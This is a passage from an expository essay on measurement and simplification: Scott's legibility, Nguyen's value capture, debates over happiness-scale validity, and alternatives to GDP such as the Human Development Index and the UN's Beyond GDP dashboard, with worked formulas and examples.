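Formal methods can also work much better than the local practices they replace. Long before vaccination, people in India, China, the Middle East and Europe protected themselves from smallpox by scratching material from a mild case into the skin or inhaling it. By Scott's figures, this killed 1 to 3 percent of those treated, while an epidemic killed one or two people in six. Edward Jenner's vaccine, introduced in 1798, killed about one in a thousand. The older practice was an achievement of metis, but few people would choose it today.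 Scott also accepts that people gladly gave up many old skills, such as lighting fires with flint, and that guilds and other groups often kept practical knowledge to themselves. Losing metis does serious harm only where the standard method that replaces it works worse or still depends on metis.

### What data lose when they travel

Simplification loses information even when officials don't change what they are describing. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, the University of Utah philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why this loss is inherent in large-scale data. Many people have to collect the data in the same way, so they need standard categories, which limit what they can record.

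Suppose a teacher writes that Ann finds her own proofs but panics in timed tests. Ann's next teacher, who knows the school and its tests, can use this comment. A university with ten thousand applicants cannot combine it with other teachers' comments. The university can easily compare Ann's mark of 72 with other marks, but the mark leaves out the proofs and the panic. Correcting a biased sample would not recover this information, because nobody entered it in the data.

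Nguyen applies the point to cost-benefit analysis, in which planners add up the expected financial gains and losses of a project. Planners considering a new overpass can easily find data on traffic flow, commuting times and downtown business, but they will find it much harder to measure how much less pleasant a neighbourhood has become to walk through. Even if they calculate correctly, they may favour the overpass just because its benefits were easier to count.

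Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that this trade-off applies only to data aggregated from many people in different contexts. Data about one person in one setting can keep its context. He is right that both count as data, but a ministry or a university usually wants data in order to compare many people. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a reply in the magazine, agrees with much of Nguyen's essay but argues that some sorting of people into social categories is necessary.

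### Value capture

Nguyen also worries about what metrics do to the people who use them. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes a relative who took a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it did not involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than opera or friendship.

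Nguyen defines *value capture* as a process in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and these versions come to dominate the person's practical reasoning. His other examples include likes on Twitter, citation rates and school rankings. He thinks people are vulnerable to this because clear numbers have an advantage in both private thought and public argument. For example, a pupil can justify an evening's work more easily by pointing to a higher grade than by explaining a growing interest in geometry.

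Value capture differs from Goodhart's law because it can happen even when the measure stays accurate. John and Shelley's devices may have counted perfectly, and the steps may have improved their health, but the couple's idea of a good holiday changed. Nguyen objects that people in this position have handed over the work of deciding what their values are. They take their values "off the rack" and stop adjusting them in light of their own experience. In a talk abstract for Ohio State University, he adds that outside institutions usually design the metrics for their own purposes, such as bureaucratic management.

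If value capture is common, it weakens the defence that Christiano expected to work for a while, which is that people notice bad proxies and improve them. A head teacher can notice that test scores no longer track understanding only if she still cares about understanding for its own sake. The holiday story shows how capture might work, but it is a second-hand anecdote and doesn't show how often capture happens. A metric can also help someone whose goal was vague. A person who never got round to exercising may be glad of a step count, and may drop it once they enjoy walking. Nguyen develops these ideas in *The Score*, which was newly out when Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reported on it.

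### What legible societies can do

In Scott's account, legibility increases a state's power to do both good and harm. He accepts that a government can hardly tax its citizens fairly or vaccinate their children without knowing who they are, and he credits the American Centers for Disease Control with discovering Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through its network of sample hospitals. He also describes a map that the Amsterdam statistics office made in 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The map helped the authorities round up the city's Jewish residents, and they deported some 65,000. Scott writes that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed the city's Jews.

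The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity*, looked for the benefits across many countries. They needed a measure of legibility, and found one in the ages that people give to census takers. Where people do not know their exact age and officials have no records to check it against, too many reported ages end in 0 or 5. The Myers index, which they used, measures this "age-heaping". In outline, it is

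M = ½ × Σ |p_d − 10|

where p_d is the percentage of people whose age ends in the digit d, after a correction for the fact that older people are fewer. If 28 percent of ages end in 0, 20 percent in 5 and 6.5 percent in each of the other eight digits, the differences from 10 add up to 56, and M is 28. At least 28 percent of the people would have to report a different final digit to make the spread even.

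According to *Lee, Zhang*, Knowt's study notes on the article, the data came from 370 censuses between 1960 and 2012. Lee and Zhang predicted that states with more accurate age data would be better at taxation and at providing public goods, and their results supported this. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer reached a similar conclusion about taxation by combining cross-country statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile. Governments also need legibility to pay benefits. *Going the Last Mile* (2025), an article on pensions and welfare programmes in Latin America, quotes a later work by Scott and colleagues, who wrote that a state with large-scale plans for its people's welfare must be able to locate each citizen "uniquely and unambiguously".

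The age measure is itself a proxy and may not measure what it is meant to. *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, a study of nineteenth-century Italy, found that age-heaping reflected people's numeracy as well as their culture and the capacity of the state. A country with good schools might therefore have accurate age data and high tax revenue without the first causing the second. Historians can trace which came first in Argentina and Chile, which helps, but two countries are a small sample.

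These findings make Scott's choice of cases more important. He set out to explain failures, so we cannot learn from his book how often simplification fails. His claim about the worst disasters is narrower. He argues that they required four things together: a legible society, an overconfident faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a population too weak to resist. Failures are suitable evidence for this claim, since a single disaster of this kind without one of the four would refute it. But the claim also implies that legibility alone does not produce catastrophe. Scott drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge development scheme in the democratic United States, which would have been a useful comparison, but he cut it to save space.

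### Language models and the need for categories

Much of the case for standard categories is that people can only read so much. No official can read a million letters from tenants, so a housing office sends out a form with boxes to tick. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, could read all the letters and pick out complaints that the form has no box for. It could also reread them to answer new questions. To this extent, language models reduce the need to simplify in advance.

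But Scott gave a second reason for simplification, which faster reading does not remove. Officials have narrow purposes and need facts they can compare and add up. If the housing office can afford to repair only a thousand homes, it has to rank the letters, and any ranking must ignore some differences between tenants. The same holds for a finance ministry that wants a single figure such as gross domestic product. If a model does the ranking, the simplification takes place inside the model, where tenants may find it harder to inspect or challenge than a box on a form. If every housing office used the same model, its mistakes would also recur everywhere, whereas human readers would make different ones. Once tenants learned which phrases moved a letter up the list, they would use them.

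Reading text does not help with knowledge that nobody has written down. When Scott lived in a Malaysian village, an elderly neighbour named Mat Isa saved a mango tree from red ants by luring black ants to nest in dried palm leaves and then placing the leaves against the trunk. Mat Isa explained the method only when Scott asked, and reluctantly, because he found it too ordinary to discuss. Someone might pay an expert to record such a skill as training data, but the buyer would first have to know that the skill exists. Agricultural advisers in the region mostly dealt with rice, fertilizer and loans, and Scott doubted that many would have thought to ask about ants.

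## Reported happiness and how well a life goes

Governments now ask people directly how well their lives are going, because no official register records it. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks such questions of hundreds of thousands of people, as Kaiser and Oswald (2022) note in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*. The answers can guide policy only if they concern the right thing and if the arithmetic that analysts do with them is valid.

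### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use *wellbeing* to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. They usually sort theories of it into three families, and each would require a different measure:

- *Hedonism* holds that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. A measure would have to record how good or bad each moment feels and add up the moments.
- *Desire theories* hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. A measure would have to establish what people want, how strongly they want it, and whether they have really got it.
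- *Objective list theories* hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better even for someone who does not want or enjoy them. A measure would have to cover every item on the list and give each one a weight.

Suppose Maria wants a faithful husband and believes she has one, but he is deceiving her and she never finds out. If the deception never affects how she feels, hedonism implies that her life goes no worse for it. A desire theory implies that her life goes worse, because she wanted him to be faithful and not just to seem so. Most objective list theories imply the same, because their lists include knowledge or genuine love. But Maria would give the same answer on a survey whether or not he was faithful, so we can't tell from her answer whether he is deceiving her.

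### Ladders, prompts and wellbeing-adjusted life years

The psychologist Hadley Cantril devised the *life ladder*, in which people imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. In other surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives on a similar scale. In *experience sampling*, a phone prompts people at various moments of the day to report how they feel right then.

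Experience sampling comes closest to measuring what a hedonist wants to know. A life ladder records a person's judgment of her life, which may differ from how she feels. Someone nursing a dying parent may have few pleasant hours and still rate her life highly because she thinks she is doing the right thing.

Economists also use life satisfaction to compare policies. Their unit, the *wellbeing-adjusted life year* or WELLBY, is a gain of one point on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. A programme that raises ten people from 5 to 6 for two years produces 20 WELLBYs, and so does one that raises ten other people from 2 to 3 for the same time. The calculation therefore assumes that every step on the scale is equally large, and that this size is the same for everyone. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effects on happiness,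 calls these assumptions linearity and comparability.

Comparing longer lives with happier ones also requires a zero, the level at which an extra year adds nothing. In a pilot survey of 128 people by the Happier Lives Institute, respondents on average put the neutral point of the scale at 5.3 and the point at which they were indifferent between life and death at 1.3. An extra year at level 4 would count as a loss of 1.3 points if the zero is the neutral point, but as a gain of 2.7 if it is the point of indifference.

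### Bond and Lang's objection

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that happiness surveys usually cannot show even which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose a survey offers three answers, 1 for "not too happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 3 for "very happy". Everyone in group A answers 2, while half of group B answers 1 and half answers 3. If people's answers give only an order, any increasing numbers will represent them equally well:

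| Scores for the three answers | Mean of group A | Mean of group B | Happier on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 6 | 2 | 3.5 | B |
| 1, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.5 | A |

The ranking can change because B has more people than A at both the top and the bottom. If B had at least as many people as A above every dividing line between answers, no rescoring could put A ahead. Statisticians call this condition *first-order stochastic dominance*.

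*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) takes the objection further by pointing out that people who give the same answer need not be equally happy. "Pretty happy" covers a range of feelings, so an analyst has to estimate how happiness is distributed within each answer's range. In an example from a draft of the paper (Bond and Lang, 2014), this estimate changes which of two groups is happier on average. In group P, 20 percent are very happy, 25 percent pretty happy and 55 percent not too happy. In group Q the figures are 15, 30 and 55. P is ahead under any scoring that gives happier answers higher scores. But if happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with the dividing lines between the answers at 0 and 1, the means are −0.18 for P and −0.14 for Q, so Q is ahead. P's larger share of very happy people implies a wider curve, which also puts more people far below zero.

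In the draft's next version, Bond and Lang (2016) showed that two bell curves with different spreads always cross, so neither group can dominate the other. One of their examples has a group R with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and a group S with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. S looks happier. But below about the 13th percentile, S's members are unhappier than R's. An analyst can give those people more influence by replacing each happiness level X with

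Y = −e^(−cX),

where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the unhappy end of the scale. If X follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of Y is

−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2).

With c = 2, R's mean is about −0.75 and S's is about −0.77, so R has the higher mean. On this scale, each step down loses about seven times as much as the step above it. The survey answers don't rule out such a scale, though many people would find it extreme.

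Bond and Lang retested findings in nine areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results with transformations they considered plausible. According to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, their empirical companion paper, these included rankings of countries and the effects of marriage and children. Their argument applies even if everyone reports their feelings accurately and in the same way, so long as levels of happiness can only be ranked. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Lang's advice to look instead at indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. These are easier to compare, but anyone who uses them to judge how well lives go has to decide which matter and how much, as an objective list theorist does.

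### Satisfaction and later decisions

One way to check reported happiness is to see whether it predicts what people do. Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over many years. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the next.

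In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the action better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. Some margins were narrow. For Germans moving home, the model with the satisfaction score explained 9.1 percent of the variation, and the model with the other facts explained 8.9 percent. The margin was much larger for British job changes, at 4.4 percent against 2.0 percent. The chance of leaving also fell in nearly equal steps as satisfaction rose.

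Answers that predict divorce and resignation must carry real information about people's lives. It is harder to tell from these predictions whether the steps of the scale are equal. A straight line between scores and departures shows equal steps in satisfaction only if the chance of leaving falls evenly as true satisfaction rises. Nobody can check this without already having a measure of true satisfaction. Thermometer makers faced the same problem in checking whether mercury expands evenly with temperature. Bond and Lang also point out that test scores predict wages, although few people think this makes the scores more than a ranking of pupils.

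### How uneven the scale would have to be

A more direct reply asks how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn published findings. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, scored unevenness with

C = √(variance of the gaps between neighbouring scores ÷ the largest variance possible).

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap spans the whole scale. For the scores 1, 2 and 6, the gaps are 1 and 4, and C is 0.6.

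Kaiser and Lepinteur then estimated C for 1,268 people in Britain by four methods. They told half of the participants to treat the life satisfaction scale as having equal steps, and compared their answers with those of the other half. They asked people to rate their height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall", and later asked for it in feet and inches. They did the same with weight. They also had people set the gaps themselves with sliders. The estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. The larger steps fell in different places on the scale depending on the method, which makes the unevenness hard to correct for, but all four estimates suggested that it was mild. They therefore called rescorings with C up to 0.15 plausible.

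Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,513 estimates from 72 economics papers on wellbeing. Some rescoring of the answers could reverse the direction of about 60 percent of the estimates, but a plausible rescoring could reverse only 18 percent. It could hardly ever reverse the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. This is good evidence that most well-supported findings about what goes with higher or lower wellbeing do not depend on exactly equal steps between answers. It doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang, because Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that everyone uses the scale alike. They also asked people to place themselves within their chosen answer. This extra detail barely changed the results, but that check assumed equal steps.

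The size of effects is much less certain, and WELLBY calculations depend on it. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the drop in wellbeing that goes with unemployment to the rise that goes with higher household income. In studies that compare different people at one time, the average ratio is 2.37 when the steps between answers are treated as equal. Because these studies use the logarithm of income, offsetting unemployment would take an income about 11 times as high (e^2.37). Plausible rescorings move the ratio between 1.32 and 3.29, so the multiple could be from about 4 to 27. In studies that follow the same people over time, the ratio runs from 3.23 to 9.14, which would imply multiples from about 25 to over 9,000. A government can fairly conclude from such data that unemployment is bad for people, but it has much weaker grounds for putting a sum of money on the harm.

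### People who use the scale differently

Two people who feel the same may give different numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to correct for this with *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, they showed people circles in different shades and asked how dark each was, from 0 to 100. If one person rates three circles 60, 70 and 80 while the average respondent rates them 50, 60 and 70, that person seems to add ten points, so the researchers would adjust that person's 80 for life satisfaction to 70.

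In their model, each person's answers differ from the average person's by a *shifter*, which moves all the answers up or down, and a *stretcher*, which spreads them out or squeezes them together:

reported level = shifter + stretcher × level on the average person's scale.

Among 3,358 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found large differences in both. Correcting for the differences common to all kinds of question hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. Measured inequality in wellbeing changed most, with the variance between people falling by more than half once the researchers also removed random errors in answering. As a check, they applied the correction to people's ratings of their own height, and it brought the ratings closer to their height in physical units.

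The method assumes that people see the circles alike, as Kaiser (2026) notes in comments on Benjamin and colleagues' paper. It also assumes that people carry some of their habits from rating circles to rating their own lives. Short descriptions of imaginary people's lives would be closer to the subject, but respondents may fill in missing details from their own experience. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few focal numbers on the scale, which does not fit the model, and that education predicts who does so. Ignoring this makes education look less beneficial than it is, which may explain why earlier studies found that it did little for life satisfaction or even reduced it.

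### Adaptation, rescaling and shrunken hopes

Suppose a man rates his life at 7, then at 4 after an accident leaves him disabled, and at 7 again three years later. He may have adapted and now find his days as good as before. He may feel worse than he used to but have changed what he means by 7. Or he may be satisfied with less because he has stopped hoping for things he can no longer have. His survey answers would be the same in all three cases.

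There is evidence that people rescale their answers. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again after a median of seven weeks, they estimated that only about half of the variation in shifters had persisted, compared with nearly 90 percent for stretchers. They warn that such changes could look like adaptation. The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025) used old American surveys in which people rated both their present lives and their lives some years earlier. People rate the past on their current scale, so comparing these ratings with those given at the time indicates how the scale has moved. After this correction, Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the uncorrected answers showed little change. The correction depends on accurate memories, and people who like to think life has improved may remember the past as worse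 than it was.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more concerned that people in lasting poverty or subjection often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. Philosophers call wants reduced in this way *adaptive preferences*. One of Sen's examples is a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were especially deprived. Better scales would not answer this objection, since the widows may have reported their feelings accurately. Sen proposed judging people's lives by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life.

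Sen's argument is strong where people lack information or have never had an alternative, but it becomes risky when outsiders use it to dismiss any contentment that surprises them. Many disabled people report good lives and object when others assume they must have lowered their standards. A hedonist would say that if the man's days feel as good as before, his wellbeing has recovered. An objective list theorist would ask which friendships and activities he has kept.

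### Can statistics settle what wellbeing is?

Psychologists usually validate a wellbeing questionnaire by checking whether people's answers to its questions correlate with each other, and whether its scores rise and fall with things that should accompany wellbeing, such as health and friendship. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron accept that this method could be sound in principle, because it tests a measure against everything people know about wellbeing, which should include philosophical arguments about what wellbeing is. But they argue that in practice researchers avoid theory and look mainly at correlations.

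If a questionnaire about pleasure and another about meaning correlate equally well with health, income and friendship, the statistics do not show which one measures wellbeing. They do not settle Maria's case either, because her satisfaction may correlate with everything it should while her husband deceives her. Validation can expose a bad questionnaire, such as one whose scores change with little besides the weather, but choosing between a pleasant life and a meaningful one takes an argument about values. Alexandrova also doubts that one theory will suit every purpose. Doing well may mean something different for a small child than for a patient with a chronic illness, so she wants researchers to develop and defend an account of wellbeing for the people they study.

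The *Global Flourishing Study*, whose first results Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues published in 2025, is fairly explicit about what it counts as a life going well. It asked more than 200,000 people in 22 countries two questions on each of six subjects: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest. Across all the countries combined, people under 50 tended to report less flourishing than older people. The six subjects cover more than life satisfaction, but people still rated themselves on all of them, even character. Some of the gap between Indonesia and Japan may reflect how willing people in each country are to choose high numbers. Averaging the subjects also gives each a fixed weight, and no correlation can justify those weights.

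### Chatbots and their users' wellbeing

A company that runs a chatbot can count messages and minutes automatically, but it has to ask users how they are doing. OpenAI and MIT did so in a randomized trial, which they describe in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Each was assigned a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

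The study measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5. Participants also reported how much they socialized with other people. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who had personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. In all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and socialized less.

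The trial gives better evidence about voices and topics than about heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned each person's voice and topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. An automated OpenAI analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users could therefore hide serious effects on a few.

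The questionnaires also cover only part of wellbeing. Loneliness is a painful feeling, so a hedonist would count it directly, while dependence may matter more to someone whose objective list includes autonomy. Sen's worry also applies, because a user who has come to expect only a chatbot's company might report little loneliness. A four-week trial would probably end before anyone's expectations changed that much.

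## Measuring national welfare beyond GDP

Governments watch *gross domestic product* (GDP) much more closely than happiness scores. When people say that the economy grew, they usually mean that GDP rose. GDP is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a quarter or a year, excluding those that firms use up in making other products. The price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour, so statisticians don't count the flour separately. They value most goods and services at market prices, and free public services such as state schools at what they cost to run.

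### What GDP leaves out

Suppose two neighbours each stop looking after their own children and pay the other $20,000 a year to do it. GDP rises by $40,000, although the children get no more care. GDP also leaves out leisure, so a country looks richer if its workers give up their holidays to work. Because GDP is a total, it rises by the same amount whether extra income goes to billionaires or to the poor, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026).

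GDP does not account for the natural resources that production uses up. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026), Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, write that GDP rises when a forest is cut down but not when it is left standing. Free digital services are another gap. When people replace road atlases with a free map on their phones, GDP loses the atlas sales, and the map adds nothing directly because its users pay nothing.

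The economist Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its income (Center for Global Development, *Beyond GDP*). Van de Ven (2022) describes how economists rebuilt the national accounts around Keynes's theory, which links output to income, consumption, investment and saving. These accounts nonetheless suited governments that wanted to manage total spending. The Marshall Plan, America's programme of aid to rebuild Europe, helped to spread them, and the first worldwide standard followed in 1953.

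### A single figure built from economic theory

In *Beyond GDP?* (2010, revised 2015), Jones and Klenow tried to combine several of the missing goods into one number. They imagine someone who must live as a randomly chosen member of a country's population, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, how much they will work, or how long they will live. The measure, λ, is the fraction of American consumption at which a random life in the United States would be as attractive as a random life in the other country. If λ is 0.9, a random life in the other country is as attractive as one in a United States where everyone consumes 10 percent less.

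The value of one year of life is

u = ū + log C + v(ℓ),

where C is consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of time spent on leisure or on unpaid work at home, and ū is a constant that sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. In a simplified version of the model, the comparison becomes

log λ = [(e − e_US) / e_US] × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2) + (log c − log c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − (σ² − σ²_US)/2.

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption and σ² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption, a measure of inequality. The formula adds four terms:

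- The life expectancy term takes the percentage difference in length of life and multiplies it by the value of a year of life in the country concerned.
- The consumption term replaces income, because people do not yet benefit from the part of income that a country invests.
- The leisure term credits countries where people spend fewer hours in paid work.
- The inequality term follows from the logarithm. A rise from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth as much as one from $50,000 to $100,000, so a given total does more good when people share it more equally.

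France had 67.2 percent of American income per person in 2005. Jones and Klenow's full calculation, which uses household surveys and also allows for unequal working hours, starts from that figure:

| | United States | France | Change in log of French figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 77.4 | 80.1 | +0.155 |
| Consumption as a share of income | 0.897 | 0.790 | −0.152 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | +0.083 |
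| Inequality of consumption (standard deviation of log) | 0.538 | 0.422 | +0.102 |
| Inequality of hours worked (standard deviation) | 1,091 | 747 | +0.124 |

The changes add up to 0.312. Since e^0.312 is about 1.37, French welfare comes out at 91.8 percent of the American level. The exact figure depends on data and method. Jones and Klenow put it at 97 percent in a draft called *Welfare Across Countries and Time*, and at 94 percent in another version of that draft. In all three versions, France is much closer to the United States in welfare than in income.

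Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, welfare and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, partly because consumption is a large part of both figures. The correlation is also high because the richest country's income is more than 64 times the poorest's, which makes gaps of 25 to 50 percent between welfare and income look small. GDP is therefore a good guide to whether Americans are better off than Malawians, but gaps of that size make it a poor guide when comparing countries with similar incomes, such as the United States and France.

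The theory still requires value judgments. Jones and Klenow chose ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with earlier studies. They also apply one set of preferences to everyone and omit illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. The most troubling choice is how they treat early death in poor countries. Life expectancy was about 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa, but early death reduced measured welfare less in Malawi because the formula gives a year of life there a lower value. Jones and Klenow admit that this result "seems extreme" for very poor countries. Their alternative calculation values lost years at the American level, which makes the poorest countries look even worse off.

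### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990, is a composite index, meaning one that combines scores on different subjects. It covers life expectancy, education and income, and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a country scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The index is their *geometric mean*, the cube root of their product:

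(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.36^(1/3) ≈ 0.711.

Until 2010 the index used the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, which would be (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.733. The programme changed the formula because an arithmetic mean lets a high score on one component fully make up for a low score on another. A country with 0.733 on all three components would get 0.733 from either formula, so the first country's uneven scores lower its index by about 0.022.

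The change had an effect that most users of the index probably did not notice. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out how much extra income would make up for losing one year of life expectancy while the index stayed the same. When a formula multiplies its scores, what matters is the percentage by which each one changes. A year's loss lowers the life expectancy score by a fraction 1/(L − L_min), where L is life expectancy and L_min is the bottom of the scale. The income score uses the logarithm of income y above a minimum y_min, so an extra dollar raises it by a fraction 1/[y × ln(y/y_min)]. A year of life is therefore worth about

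y × ln(y/y_min) / (L − L_min)

dollars. Take scales that start at $150 and 20 years. In a country with an income of $165 and a life expectancy of 45, a year of life is worth about 63 cents. In one with $30,000 and 80 years, it is worth about $2,650. The first country's income score is so close to zero that a few cents raise it by a large percentage.

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), Ravallion found the same pattern in the real index. The index implicitly valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries, more than 17,000 times as much, although average incomes differed by a factor of only 460. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. Ravallion added that the index values schooling at many times its economic return.

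Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, replied that such money values are irrelevant to it and even incorrect to calculate. But he also agreed that the old formula was deficient because its trade-offs were constant, as Ravallion (2010) pointed out in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. If the old formula can be faulted for its trade-offs, so can the new one. The trade-offs also matter in practice, since they determine whether a country rises or falls in the index when its economy grows while its hospitals are collapsing.

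A better formula has proved hard to find. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the HDI with the kind of index Ravallion preferred. That index has more sensible trade-offs, but the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. A designer who checks only the final ranking could therefore miss a serious fault in the formula.

### Dashboards of separate indicators

A *dashboard* reports each indicator separately, so there is no need to choose a formula for combining them. The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended this approach in their 2009 report for a French government commission on the limits of GDP. They compared a country to a car. The driver needs to know both the speed and the fuel left, and would learn nothing useful from one number that combined them.

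The United Nations is now considering a worldwide dashboard. Guterres appointed a group of experts in May 2025, with Stiglitz among them, and the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes 31 indicators:

| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, reported discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
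| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, time spent on unpaid care and housework |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people, young people without work or training |

The list covers several things GDP omits, including unpaid work, inequality and nature, but it has no indicator for leisure or for what people gain from free digital services. The experts concluded that some human rights violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and they want governments to monitor these by other means.

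A dashboard doesn't show whether welfare has improved overall if loneliness falls while greenhouse gas emissions rise. The experts therefore also wanted a headline figure, but they could not agree on one. One candidate was household income per person, adjusted for income inequality. Another would also reduce the figure for poor results in areas such as health and the environment, but researchers have not yet estimated suitable weights for many of these areas. The experts described the HDI's equal weights as "essentially arbitrary".

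Governments are divided too. Some want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index, according to a paper sent to member states in September (United Nations, 2026). Talks are due to resume in November 2026 and lead toward negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

### Depletion and free digital services

Statisticians are also changing the accounts from which they calculate GDP. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the new edition of the international rulebook, gives more prominence to *net domestic product*:

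net domestic product = GDP − wear and tear on buildings and machines − depletion of natural resources.

Under the new national accounting rules, if a country has a GDP of 100, its machines lose 12 in value, and it uses up oil worth 8, then its net domestic product is 80. The older rules did not count the lost oil as a cost of production (Singh, 2025). The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024) recommended net domestic product as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", to be used alongside GDP. Unpaid housework is still outside the core accounts. Japan's Cabinet Office lists it among the extended accounts, which are optional for each country. Full use of the new rules is planned for 2030, but the High-Level Expert Group expects many countries to find that hard.

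The experts also expect much of the value of free digital services to remain outside GDP. Economists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis have tried to estimate this value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a set time, and paying some of them to go without it. If a million people would each need at least $20 to give up a free map app for a month, the app is worth at least $20 million a month to them, even though it adds nothing directly to GDP. Researchers can ask the same question about a free AI chatbot.

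These estimates can put a value on a service that has no price, but a high value does not prove that the service makes people's lives better. A student might demand $50 to leave a social network that all her classmates use, and still prefer that none of them used it. Someone who depends on a chatbot for company might also demand a lot to give it up. The High-Level Expert Group raises a broader concern, arguing that it would be "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone when it may bring both faster growth and mass unemployment.

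### Effects on budgets and laws

Some governments have written wellbeing into their procedures. For New Zealand's 2019 "Wellbeing Budget", ministers had to explain how their spending proposals would serve a set of wellbeing priorities. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to set wellbeing objectives and consider future generations. The United Nations reports that the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, the Green Book, is linked to 59 wellbeing indicators, and that Mexico has matched 21 of the UN experts' 31 indicators to its own data.

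It is much harder to show that the measures changed government decisions. New Zealand's 2019 budget gave a large sum to mental health, but an official inquiry had called for better services the year before, so the government might have spent the money anyway. The Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway around Newport in 2019. The commissioner who oversees the wellbeing law had opposed the road, but ministers also cited its cost. A law like the Welsh one gives opponents of a project an argument they can use in public, but it is still unclear how often that argument succeeds.

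### The case for a narrow figure

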